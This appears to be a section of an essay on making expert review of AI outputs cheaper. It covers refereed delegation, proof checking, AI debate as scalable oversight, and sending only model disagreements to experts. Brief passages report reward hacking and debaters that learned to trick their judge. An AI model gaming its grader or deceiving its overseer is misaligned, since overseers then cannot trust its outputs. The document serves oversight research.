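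Several commenters on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* questioned this division. One argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking, citing two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. Someone has to realise that one experiment measured something else, such as how quickly the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith agreed that such thinking matters, but replied that once someone suggests the explanation, experiments can probably test it.

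The commenter was not satisfied, because a researcher can usually check a gap that a model points out in a paper, but not the model's claim that a paper has no gaps. Carlsmith answered that researchers in other fields face the same difficulty and have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

Another commenter preferred to describe progress as easy or hard to verify. In geology, supporters of plate tectonics could keep gathering evidence until the doubters gave in. Philosophers have no comparable way to end an argument, so people with bad ideas can rise to senior positions and hire others who share those ideas. If that is right, even a broad consensus among philosophers may reflect hiring more than truth.

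Experts can also agree and be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers may not get a safe chance to correct themselves. If they wrongly judge an AI system safe, its developer may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

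A particular concern is how experts combine evidence. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Two experts who agree about each study can therefore reach very different conclusions about the system if they disagree about whether the studies are independent.

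Using AI to do the research could make these errors harder to find. Training a model to win reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The models may also make some of the same mistakes.

A comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a different worry that everyone may be judging the wrong question. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specifications required. Engineers could agree that the equipment worked, but researchers from outside their field, who studied how pilots misunderstand automation, had to show that meeting the specification was the wrong test of safety.

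## Ways to make an expensive disagreement cheaper to settle

Experts are expensive partly because they usually have to read a whole proof, report or medical record before giving a verdict. One of the two main ways to get more from their time is to narrow the disagreement so the judge has only a small piece to check, which lowers v, the running cost of a verdict. The other is to turn a verdict into a rule that can settle later disagreements of the same kind, which spreads the cost over a larger n.

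### Finding the step where two computations diverge

Suppose a bank has two computers apply the same 1,024 transactions to its accounts, in the same order, and they report different final balances. Instead of repeating all 1,024 transactions, an auditor can ask both computers for the balances after transaction 512. If they match, the computers diverged later, so she asks about transaction 768. If they differ, she asks about transaction 256. Each round halves the number of transactions left to search, so after ten rounds she has found a single transaction with matching balances before it and different ones after it. She then applies that transaction herself to see which computer got it wrong.

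A million steps would take 20 rounds, and a billion would take 30. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposed this kind of procedure for people who rent computing power from companies they don't fully trust. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that works with Windows programs.

A real program's state includes everything in its memory, which may be many gigabytes, so the servers send a hash of the state instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Once a server has sent its hash, it can't later claim a different state. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory.

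A referee can settle a dispute between two computations by checking the first step where their logs differ, and that check can be tiny. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) gives an example with the functions F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. A server that computes F(5) logs each call and result, including H(10) = 11, G(5) = 22 and F(5) = 28. Suppose another server reports F(5) = 30 because its log has G(5) = 24. The logs match up to H(10) = 11 and differ on the next line, so the referee only has to double 11 to check G(5).

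If nine out of ten servers collude on a false result, they win a majority vote, but with this method the referee can still identify the honest server by comparing it with the others.

### Two phases for neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts this search to neural networks. Suppose a client pays two companies to train the same model on the same data, and they return different weights.

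Phase 1 finds the training step where the companies' runs diverged. Each company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in its training, and sends their hashes to the referee. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differs. The companies then rerun the training just before that checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they reach a single step. Each round has fewer than 100 hashes, so Verde sends them all at once, which is quicker than a binary search.

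With 20 checkpoints per round, each company reruns about 5% of the training (1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on). With 100 checkpoints, it reruns about 1%. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, the extra checkpoints raise the storage needed from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

Phase 2 finds the disputed operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. If the companies had the same inputs for it but different outputs, the referee redoes the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

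The client still pays for at least two full training runs, and exact comparison makes both slower. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies could get different weights. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that keeps the order the same across chips. It made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower on an A100 chip and 374% slower on the smaller T4.

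Two such runs cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run on the A100, and 9.5 times as much on the T4. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct costs far more, at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. But the client pays the extra cost of the two runs on every job, even when the companies agree.

*TAO* (2025) describes a system that doesn't need identical results. It allows each operation a margin of error and looks for one where the results differ by more than rounding can explain. When the theoretical limit on rounding error is too loose to settle the case, a committee decides by majority vote.

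### When this kind of search works

Refereed delegation has four conditions:

- Both parties start from the same state, so there is a point of agreement to search from.
- Anyone who repeats a step correctly gets the same result.
- The referee can check the last disputed step.
- At least one party has done the whole computation correctly.

If both parties make mistakes in different places, the referee will catch one party's mistake and accept the other's wrong result. If both make the same mistake, their results will match and nobody will call the referee.

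Two language models rarely meet these conditions when they answer a question in their own words. One may begin its advice on the torn knee cartilage with the patient's age and the other with the scan, so "step 512" of one answer would not correspond to "step 512" of the other.

A disagreement is easier to settle when both models fill in the same form. If two models prepare a tax return with the same numbered lines, a program can find the first line where they differ. An accountant may still have to judge whether a home office is deductible, but won't have to review the whole return.

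### Choosing a model with one experiment

A similar idea can reduce the number of experiments a researcher has to run. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know which of two models predicts protein interactions more accurately. Two "provers" offer to help, and each may be promoting a different model. One of them is honest, but the researcher doesn't know which. In outline, the procedure is:

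1. Take a random sample of the proteins on which the two models' predictions differ.
2. Ask both provers for the true result for each protein in the sample.
3. If the provers contradict each other, pick one protein on which they do and run that experiment.
4. Discard the reports of the prover who was wrong, and use the other's reports to count each model's errors.

One experiment is enough because it exposes the dishonest prover, whose other reports no longer matter. When predictions are either right or wrong, the chosen model will almost certainly make at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one, where ε is a margin the researcher sets. For example, if the better model is wrong about 1% of proteins and ε is 0.1, the chosen model will almost certainly be wrong about no more than 1.1%. When errors differ in size, the limit rises to 3 + ε times the better model's error. With only one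 prover, the researcher would have to check almost every protein to do as well.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the honest prover has to know the true results and must run the experiments if nobody else has. One version of the procedure has the provers check 1 + 1/ε² results, or about 100 for ε = 0.1. This helps a researcher whose provers already have the data, but is of little use to one who would have to pay for their experiments.

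Finding the proteins on which the models differ can also take an enormous amount of computation. If each input is 50 bits long, there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and the models may differ on only a handful. A prover who knows nothing about the models in advance may have to try every input. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid exponential work, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as most experts believe. The work becomes manageable if the researcher accepts a small fixed rate of extra errors, say one per thousand proteins, because a random sample of inputs is then enough.

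The verdict is about which model is better overall. It settles which one is right about a particular protein only if that protein was in the experiment.

### Pointing to an error in a proof

A critic can point to a faulty step in a proof written in ordinary language, even though there are no machine states to compare. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps a model acting as a judge. GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance) when it judged whole solutions to First Proof's research problems, and 0.90 when it judged whether a specific alleged error was real and serious.

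The OSVerify system separates finding errors from confirming them. It splits a solution in two, then splits each half again, and has a model look for errors in the whole solution and in every part. The model then checks each alleged error in 16 separate calls, each time classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of these checks find the same error serious.

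Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is valid and counting the votes. They limited both methods to rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions.

| Problems | Invalid solutions left for experts after voting, out of 100 | After OSVerify | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 62 | 30 | 52% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 31 | 15 | 50% |
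| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 64 | 42 | 34% |

The average reduction was 46%, and training the model that confirms errors raised it to 57%. The saving in experts' time depends on how rare valid solutions are. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, q the share of invalid ones the system rejects, and f the share of valid ones it rejects by mistake, then the number of solutions experts read for each valid one they find is

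$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{p(1-f)}$$

If one research solution in ten is valid and f is 5%, experts would read 7.1 solutions for each valid one after voting and 5.0 after OSVerify. At about 12 hours per solution, roughly what First Proof's referees needed, that reading would take 85 hours after voting and 60 after OSVerify.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each method using the same solutions they tested it on. The results also depend heavily on how many valid solutions a user is willing to reject by mistake. When no valid solutions could be rejected, the untrained version of OSVerify couldn't reject any invalid ones on Putnam100. Nie and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

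When run with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revisions. If OSVerify finds nothing, an expert still has to read the whole paper.

### Debate between models

OSVerify's critic has no opponent, whereas in AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can settle questions that would otherwise be too hard.

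*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how debate can narrow a disagreement, using the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and another reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to check which version is installed on the live system.

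In theory, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step of a computation. The other, Bob, points to a step that is wrong, so the judge, unlike the auditor, doesn't have to search for it. For a computation with 1,024 logical steps, the judge reads ten bits to identify the step and three more to check it, one for the result and two for its inputs. For about a million steps, the total is 23 bits.

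Other theoretical papers count questions to a human instead of bits, because the number of bits doesn't measure how much of an expert's time a debate takes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as an oracle that a debate should consult as rarely as possible. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows for an oracle that may answer the same question differently each time, as real experts do.

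### Arguments that hide their flaw

Debate works poorly when the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob knows from a quick mathematical test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. Alice splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones, each ruling out factors in a certain range. At least one must be false, but Bob doesn't know which one to challenge.

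Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in earlier experiments with debate. One remedy is to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of code works, so debate would save much less work.

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. In this example, he might say 99.9% for each of the thousand ranges. Alice then has to choose a claim and argue that his probability is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing by challenging him, and Bob wins.

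This protocol can reject correct arguments that are too fragile. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent claims all being true. It has a 90% chance of holding if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only a 37% chance if each is 99% likely. People can rarely tell 99% from 99.9%, so a judge has reason to distrust such an argument even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn it. An honest Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable.

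The guarantee is an example of how hard it is to check long arguments. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

### How much debate helps a judge

Experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have evidence the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the answer was in an article that only the debaters could read, judges did better after a debate than on their own, but worse than judges who could read the article themselves. In mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over having the judge answer directly.

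On every task, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. The comparison is weak, though, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with that answer. The paper tested five pairs of models on coding problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of the pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference with the other two.

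The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to be sure of this rule, but it gives users something to measure before they pay for debates. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rounds had no measurable effect. For code and logic, a single critique may therefore be better value than a full debate.

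Debate may help people more than it helps models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had members of the public choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. About half started with a false belief about the subject. The debates were at most 600 words long, about three minutes of reading. They raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single consultant didn't help.

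An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for anyone who has to act on the verdict, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be chance.

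None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, and such training could help or hurt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) claims to provide the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their grading less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. But it also cites a study in which debaters learned to trick the judge.

### Turning verdicts into rules

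Some disagreements recur thousands of times. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a project that sorts tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 29 types, plus an option for those that fit none. Two education experts had spent six months writing and refining a codebook, the set of rules for choosing a label. The researchers started from the first version of the codebook and tried to improve it in less time.

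Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks with the early codebook. The researchers measured the models' disagreement with vote entropy, then picked 120 disputed remarks that covered as many different confusions between labels as possible. Each expert labelled 60 of these without seeing the models' answers and explained each choice, which took just under three minutes per remark. Another model then used the experts' reasons to rewrite the codebook.

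The researchers tested the result by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had already agreed on. The researchers also tried other ways of using the experts' time.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Labels that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| A model revises it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
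| Experts answer a model's questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

Asking experts to edit rules a model had written was a poor use of their time. The model had to guess which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, and refining a wrong guess doesn't help much. The experts' reasons supplied the decisions the model had been guessing at. The improvement was largest for the labels the models had disagreed on most.

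The experts labelled the disputed remarks after finishing the six-month project, so they already knew the material thoroughly. They had also supplied the labels used in the test. The result therefore does not show that three hours can replace six months. It also comes from a single project with two experts, and people new to the subject might give less useful reasons.

The cost depends heavily on whether the experts already know the material. At $100 an hour, their time on the disputed remarks cost about $560. If the new codebook were used on a million remarks and the improvement over the first version held, it would correct about 115,000 labels, at half a cent each. If the experts first needed 300 hours each to learn the material, each corrected label would cost about 53 cents. With the same learning time, but only the 4,032 remarks in the test, each would cost about $130.

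Reuse therefore works best for disagreements that come up often and for the same reason, such as those over moderation decisions or a school's rounding policy. First Proof's problems are too different from one another, since a referee's verdict on a problem about coins doesn't help settle one about Möbius bands.

A rule also repeats any mistake in the verdict behind it. If a newspaper's moderator mistakes a joke for a threat, a one-off decision removes only that comment, but a rule removes every comment like it. The mistake also becomes harder to notice, because models that follow the rule will agree with one another, and a system that sends a person only the comments models disagree about will no longer send these. The newspaper can reduce this risk by having another moderator review a random sample of the comments the rule has removed.

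## Where sending only the disagreements to experts saves most and least

Narrowing a disagreement or reusing a verdict lets the same amount of expert judgement settle more disagreements, but someone still has to decide which answers an expert should see. The simplest policies are to check no answers, all answers, or only those on which models disagree.

Suppose a company has a model find the notice period in each of its supplier contracts. The model gets 10% of the notice periods wrong, and each uncorrected mistake costs the company $200 on average. A lawyer charges $20 to check a contract and corrects 90% of the mistakes in the contracts she checks. A second model can do the same task as the first for 5 cents a contract. The models disagree on 12% of the contracts, and these contain 70% of the first model's mistakes.

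In the table, e is the first model's error rate (10%), L is the loss from an uncorrected mistake ($200), m is the price of the extra model answer (5 cents), and s is the share of mistakes that cause a disagreement (70%). As before, c is the settlement cost, r the reliability of the verdict and d the disagreement rate.

| Policy | Checking, per contract | Remaining mistakes, per contract | Total |
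|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing | eL = $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Full review | c = $20.00 | e(1 − r)L = $2.00 | $22.00 |
| Disagreements only | m + dc = $2.45 | e(1 − sr)L = $7.40 | $9.85 |

Compared with full review, routing saves (1 − d)c − m on checking, or $17.55 per contract. It also lets through mistakes that the lawyer would have caught, which cost er(1 − s)L, or $5.40. Compared with no review, routing gains esrL − m − dc, or $10.15.

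The best policy depends on how much a mistake costs. With these figures, routing is the cheapest if a mistake costs between about $39 and $650. If mistakes cost less than that, checking isn't worth the money, and if they cost more, the lawyer should read every contract. Setting the totals equal shows that such a range exists only if

$$(s-d)\,c > m$$

The disagreements must therefore contain a larger share of the mistakes than of the items (here 70% of the mistakes and 12% of the items). The expert must also be expensive enough that sending them fewer items saves more than the extra model answers cost.

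These formulas leave out several complications. Disputed items usually take longer to check than ordinary ones, so routing usually saves less than (1 − d)c. An expert may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and may be less reliable on disputed items than on the rest.

### An argument from cost

The formulas suggest an argument about where routing should help most:

1. If a check costs almost nothing, it makes sense to check every answer, so routing has almost nothing to save.
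2. The more a check costs, the more a user saves by skipping the answers on which models agree.
3. Where questions need the most judgement, checks are expensive, but models may disagree more often, share more of their mistakes and get less reliable verdicts from experts.
4. Routing should therefore save most where verdicts are expensive but decisive and disagreements are few.

Sending only the disagreements to experts saves little when checks are cheap. If a one-cent test could replace the lawyer, the second model's answer would cost five times as much as the check it might avoid. Rerunning Lean on a finished proof is a similar case. For code, routing disagreements is still useful when only the program's owner, whose time is expensive, can say what the program should do.

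Cutting the price of AI judging by a large percentage saves little money per case when the price is already low. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheaper judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to GPT-6. At one setting, it sent 23% of cases to GPT-6, and together they matched GPT-6's 90% accuracy for a third of the price. GPT-6 alone cost only $7.60 per 1,000 judgements, so the saving was about half a cent per judgement. Cutting the lawyer's fee by two-thirds would save more than $13 per contract.

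Even where expert review is expensive, sending only the disagreements to experts saves little unless the models' answers are easy to compare. First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours on each solution, so skipping some would have saved a lot of time. But no two systems write the same proof, and matching final answers don't show that the proofs are sound. Two models never produce identical business reports or slide decks either, so in practice experts have to review them all.

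### Four models and 91 papers

Testing whether routing gets worse as questions need more judgement requires results for easy and hard questions from the same project. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) provides them. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, extracted 22 facts from each of 91 papers about AI for brain imaging. The facts ranged from the name of the journal to how the researchers had validated their system. Sanlier and colleagues had sorted the facts in advance into low, medium and high complexity, and had a reference answer from experts for each.

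All four models gave the same answer on about 82% of the low-complexity items, 50% of the medium ones and 3% of the high ones. The unanimous answers matched the reference 96.6%, 73.2% and 38.1% of the time. For 1,000 items of each kind, that means:

| Complexity | Accepted because all four agree | Wrong among those accepted | Sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 823 | 28 | 177 |
| Medium | 501 | 135 | 499 |
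| High | 33 | 20 | 967 |

Routing works well for the simple facts, where it avoids 29 expert checks for each wrong answer it accepts. If experts caught every mistake, full review would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than those 29 checks. For medium complexity, routing avoids fewer than four checks per accepted wrong answer. For high complexity, it is almost the same as full review, because 97% of the items go to experts.

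Disagreement therefore rose with complexity, as expected from the argument, but the number of shared mistakes was highest for the medium items. The models seldom gave four identical answers to the hardest questions, right or wrong, so few mistakes could escape expert review.

These figures overstate the models' mistakes because they count an answer as right only if it matches the reference after light tidying, such as expanding abbreviations. Overall, the models were unanimous on 910 items, and 85.8% of those answers matched. When three reviewers compared meanings instead, they found that 86 of the 129 mismatches differed only in form, which raised the figure to 95.3%. Sanlier and colleagues don't break down the meaning-based results for unanimous answers by complexity, but they say the improvement was smallest for the most complex facts.

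Differences in wording probably inflated the number of disagreements too. All four models gave different answers on 345 items. At least one answer matched the reference word for word on 22% of these items, but at least one had the right meaning on 96%, so some of the four-way splits may have been the same answer in different words.

When answers were judged by meaning, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate model, with about 332 mistakes. At most 43 of them were on items where all the models agreed, so the disagreements contained about 87% of its mistakes, but also 54% of all the items. An expert reviewing only the disagreements would find mistakes about 1.6 times as often as one reviewing items at random. That is useful, but in the contract example the ratio was almost six.

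Sanlier and colleagues estimate that routing would reduce reviewers' effort by 59%. This comes from a model of the work, and nobody timed the reviewers. Unanimous answers count as no effort, items on which three models agree count as a fifth of a full review, and everything else counts as a full review:

$$\frac{910 \times 0 + 330 \times 0.2 + 754 \times 1}{1{,}994} \approx 41\%$$

If the quick checks took as long as full reviews, the saving would be 46%. They may well take more than a fifth as long as full reviews, since the answer three models shared was wrong in meaning 27% of the time, and a reviewer has to read carefully to notice that.

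The study can't show whether experts' verdicts also become less reliable as complexity increases. The experts agreed on a reference answer for every item, but nobody recorded how often they had disagreed before that.

### What other projects sent to people

Other projects with costly readers have had mixed results. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) examined the first stage of a systematic review, in which researchers read thousands of abstracts to find relevant studies. Their method accepted a decision only if three models agreed. In six datasets, this left 15% to 43% of the abstracts for people to read, and 81% to 99% of the accepted decisions were right.

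The models' shared answers were least accurate in the dataset where they disagreed most, which fits the argument. But the link is weak, since in another dataset the models disagreed almost as often and were still right on 96% of the abstracts they agreed on. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

Testing the models first reduces the savings. Hilkenmeier and colleagues recommend that several people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts to measure how well the models do, and that the team abandon the method if the models do badly. If people screen 10% and the models then disagree on 18% of the rest, people read about 26% of the abstracts instead of 18%.

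Extracting data from papers can leave even less work for people. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models fill in 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee surgery in children. The models gave the same response 89% of the time. Both were fully correct on 315 fields, both incomplete on 28 and both wrong on 15. Running both models cost $3.22 in total, less than a cent per field, so the price of extra answers hardly matters when a person would otherwise have to read the paper. The price can matter more with larger panels. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), five agents moderating content write 5,000 answers for 1,000 items, however few of those items need a human.

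In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) applied routing to French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Pairs of models disagreed on 20–25% of the fields in a sample of 210 columns. Yi then kept 60 columns, excluding those with low agreement or an unusual layout, and disagreement fell to 12–14%. Part of that drop came from excluding difficult material, which someone would still have to transcribe if the project needed it.

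Yi also had a person check one agreed field from each of the 60 columns, and found no mistakes. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, which would be more than 500 of the roughly 11,000 fields each pair agreed on. In an earlier test, two models both read the surname Douvillé as Douville because the accent had printed as a faint dot, and the final reviewer also missed the mistake.

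The best case for sending only disagreements to people comes from Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*. Their AI agents searched 1,784 records for trials of treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The agents agreed to include 14 trials and exclude 1,670, and could not agree on 100. Two people reviewed those 100, which were 5.6% of the records, and found 24 more eligible trials, bringing the total to 38.

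| Project | Material | Share sent to people | Problems among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Trial records | 5.6% | No systematic check |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Fields from surgical papers | About 11% | 8% incomplete, and possibly some of the 15 that both got wrong |
| Yi | Selected directory columns | 12–14% | None in 60 checks |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | Abstracts | 15–43% | 1–19% wrong |
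| Sanlier and colleagues | Low-complexity facts | 18% | 3.4% wrong |
| Sanlier and colleagues | Medium-complexity facts | 50% | 27% wrong |
| Sanlier and colleagues | High-complexity facts | 97% | 62% wrong |

We know least about the mistakes accepted in the projects with the fewest disagreements. However, Ren and colleagues' system recovered all 22 registered trials that an earlier review had included, which suggests that its agents seldom agreed to exclude an eligible trial. Still, the evidence favours sending only the disagreements to experts for work like this, where a person can read each document in minutes, the answer is short, and a careful reader can usually tell whether it is right.

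### Mistakes that survive more models

Adding more models only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on about 3% of the items, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Each added model may also be the only one to disagree on some items, so experts have more to review while some errors still go undetected.

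Shared errors hurt a majority vote more than they hurt routing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so accepting only unanimous answers would have let through a wrong one on at most 1.6% of the questions. However, a single weak model's dissent could send any question to a lawyer.

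Using models from different developers doesn't reliably help. Gorbett and colleagues paired classifiers that use models' internal activations to judge whether claims are true. The paired classifiers disagreed on only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one got wrong. Mixing model families reduced the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

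### Experts disagree where models agree

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) tested whether AI models could identify research grants among donations to American universities. Three language models labelled 121,070 short descriptions, such as "General support" or "Cancer research". Three people independently labelled a sample of 651 and then resolved their disagreements together.

All three models differed from the people's final answer on 3.8% of the sample, compared with 0.2% if their errors had been independent. The question was whether the description named research or not, so the models agreed with each other in all of these cases, and sending only the disagreements to experts would have missed them.

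The human readers disagreed with each other most often on descriptions that all three models labelled "research", such as the bare name of a field or programme. A router would accept these labels without sending them to an expert. When the models and a simpler rule-based classifier all chose "research", the final human answer matched for 95% of the money involved, but the first reader's answer matched for only 80%. The number of mistakes the router accepts therefore depends on which human answer counts as right.

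This makes the problem of unreliable verdicts more serious. Disagreement between models can be a sign that a user may need an expert's verdict, but agreement between models doesn't show that experts would agree too.

### The cost of showing that agreement is safe

A user can find out how reliable agreement is only by having experts check some of the agreed answers. If the experts check 59 at random and find no mistakes, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Having the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 checks without a mistake, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. In the contract example, 59 checks would cost $1,180 and 299 would cost $5,980. Spread over 1,000 contracts, the 299 checks add about $6 per contract, which cancels half of routing's savings over full review. Spread over 100,000 contracts, they add about 6 cents per contract.

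Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use a similar test to decide when AI answers can go out without review. One model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts grade a sample, and the system releases answers only under rules that pass a statistical test. As the experts graded more answers, the share released rose from 2.5% to about 24%, which still left about three-quarters of the questions for people to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 5%.

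### When nobody can review everything

Having experts review everything is often unrealistic. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a system that screened 56,198 web pages for medical, legal and editorial problems and queued 21,452 passages for specialists. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

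The pages it left out may still have contained mistakes. When a model rechecked 300 lower-priority pages, it flagged possible problems on 100. This doesn't show that a third of the unreviewed pages contain mistakes, because Möller had deliberately picked riskier pages and no person confirmed the problems.

If experts can check only a fixed number of items, the right baseline for routing is a random sample of the same size. A random sample that covers 12% of the items will contain about 12% of the mistakes. Routing finds a share s of the mistakes and the random sample finds about d, so the advantage of routing is again s − d.

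Some ways of choosing which items to send on do no better than random choice. In *CreateScore* (2026), a system for screening job applicants passed its 68 most uncertain decisions, out of 305, to a stronger model. Those 68 included 11 of the 57 decisions that conflicted with the reference, while a random 68 would have included about 13.

Others work well at first but lose most of their advantage over random checks as more items are reviewed. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked a model's judgements of sentiment in text by confidence. The least confident 10% contained 31% of the mistakes, about three times as many as a random sample would. The least confident half contained 83%. The 40% of items between those two cutoffs therefore contained 52% of the mistakes, only 1.3 times as many as a random sample of that size would. These two papers used one model's uncertainty, not disagreement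 between models, but routing by disagreement can be compared with random checks in the same way.

Finding mistakes also doesn't help if the next judge can't correct them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) requires that the cases a small model passes on be harder than the ones it keeps, and that the larger model do better on them. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, sending more items to a stronger model often brought smaller improvements, even though those items included more of the mistakes.

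Part of a limited budget should go to checking agreed answers, and a detector can help choose which ones to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to rank agreed claims by how likely they were to be shared mistakes. In the top tenth, 31% to 48% of the claims were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of claims, so some random checks are still needed to find mistakes it wasn't trained to detect.

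### Some mistakes matter more

The loss from a single mistake can be far above or below the average. In Koomullil's grants data, the final human answer differed from the models' majority on 41% of the descriptions, but those grants accounted for only 16% of the money. The labels were "research", "not research" and "unclear", and many of the differences were about whether a description was clear enough to classify. An expert who gives every disagreement equal time will spend much of that time on small grants.

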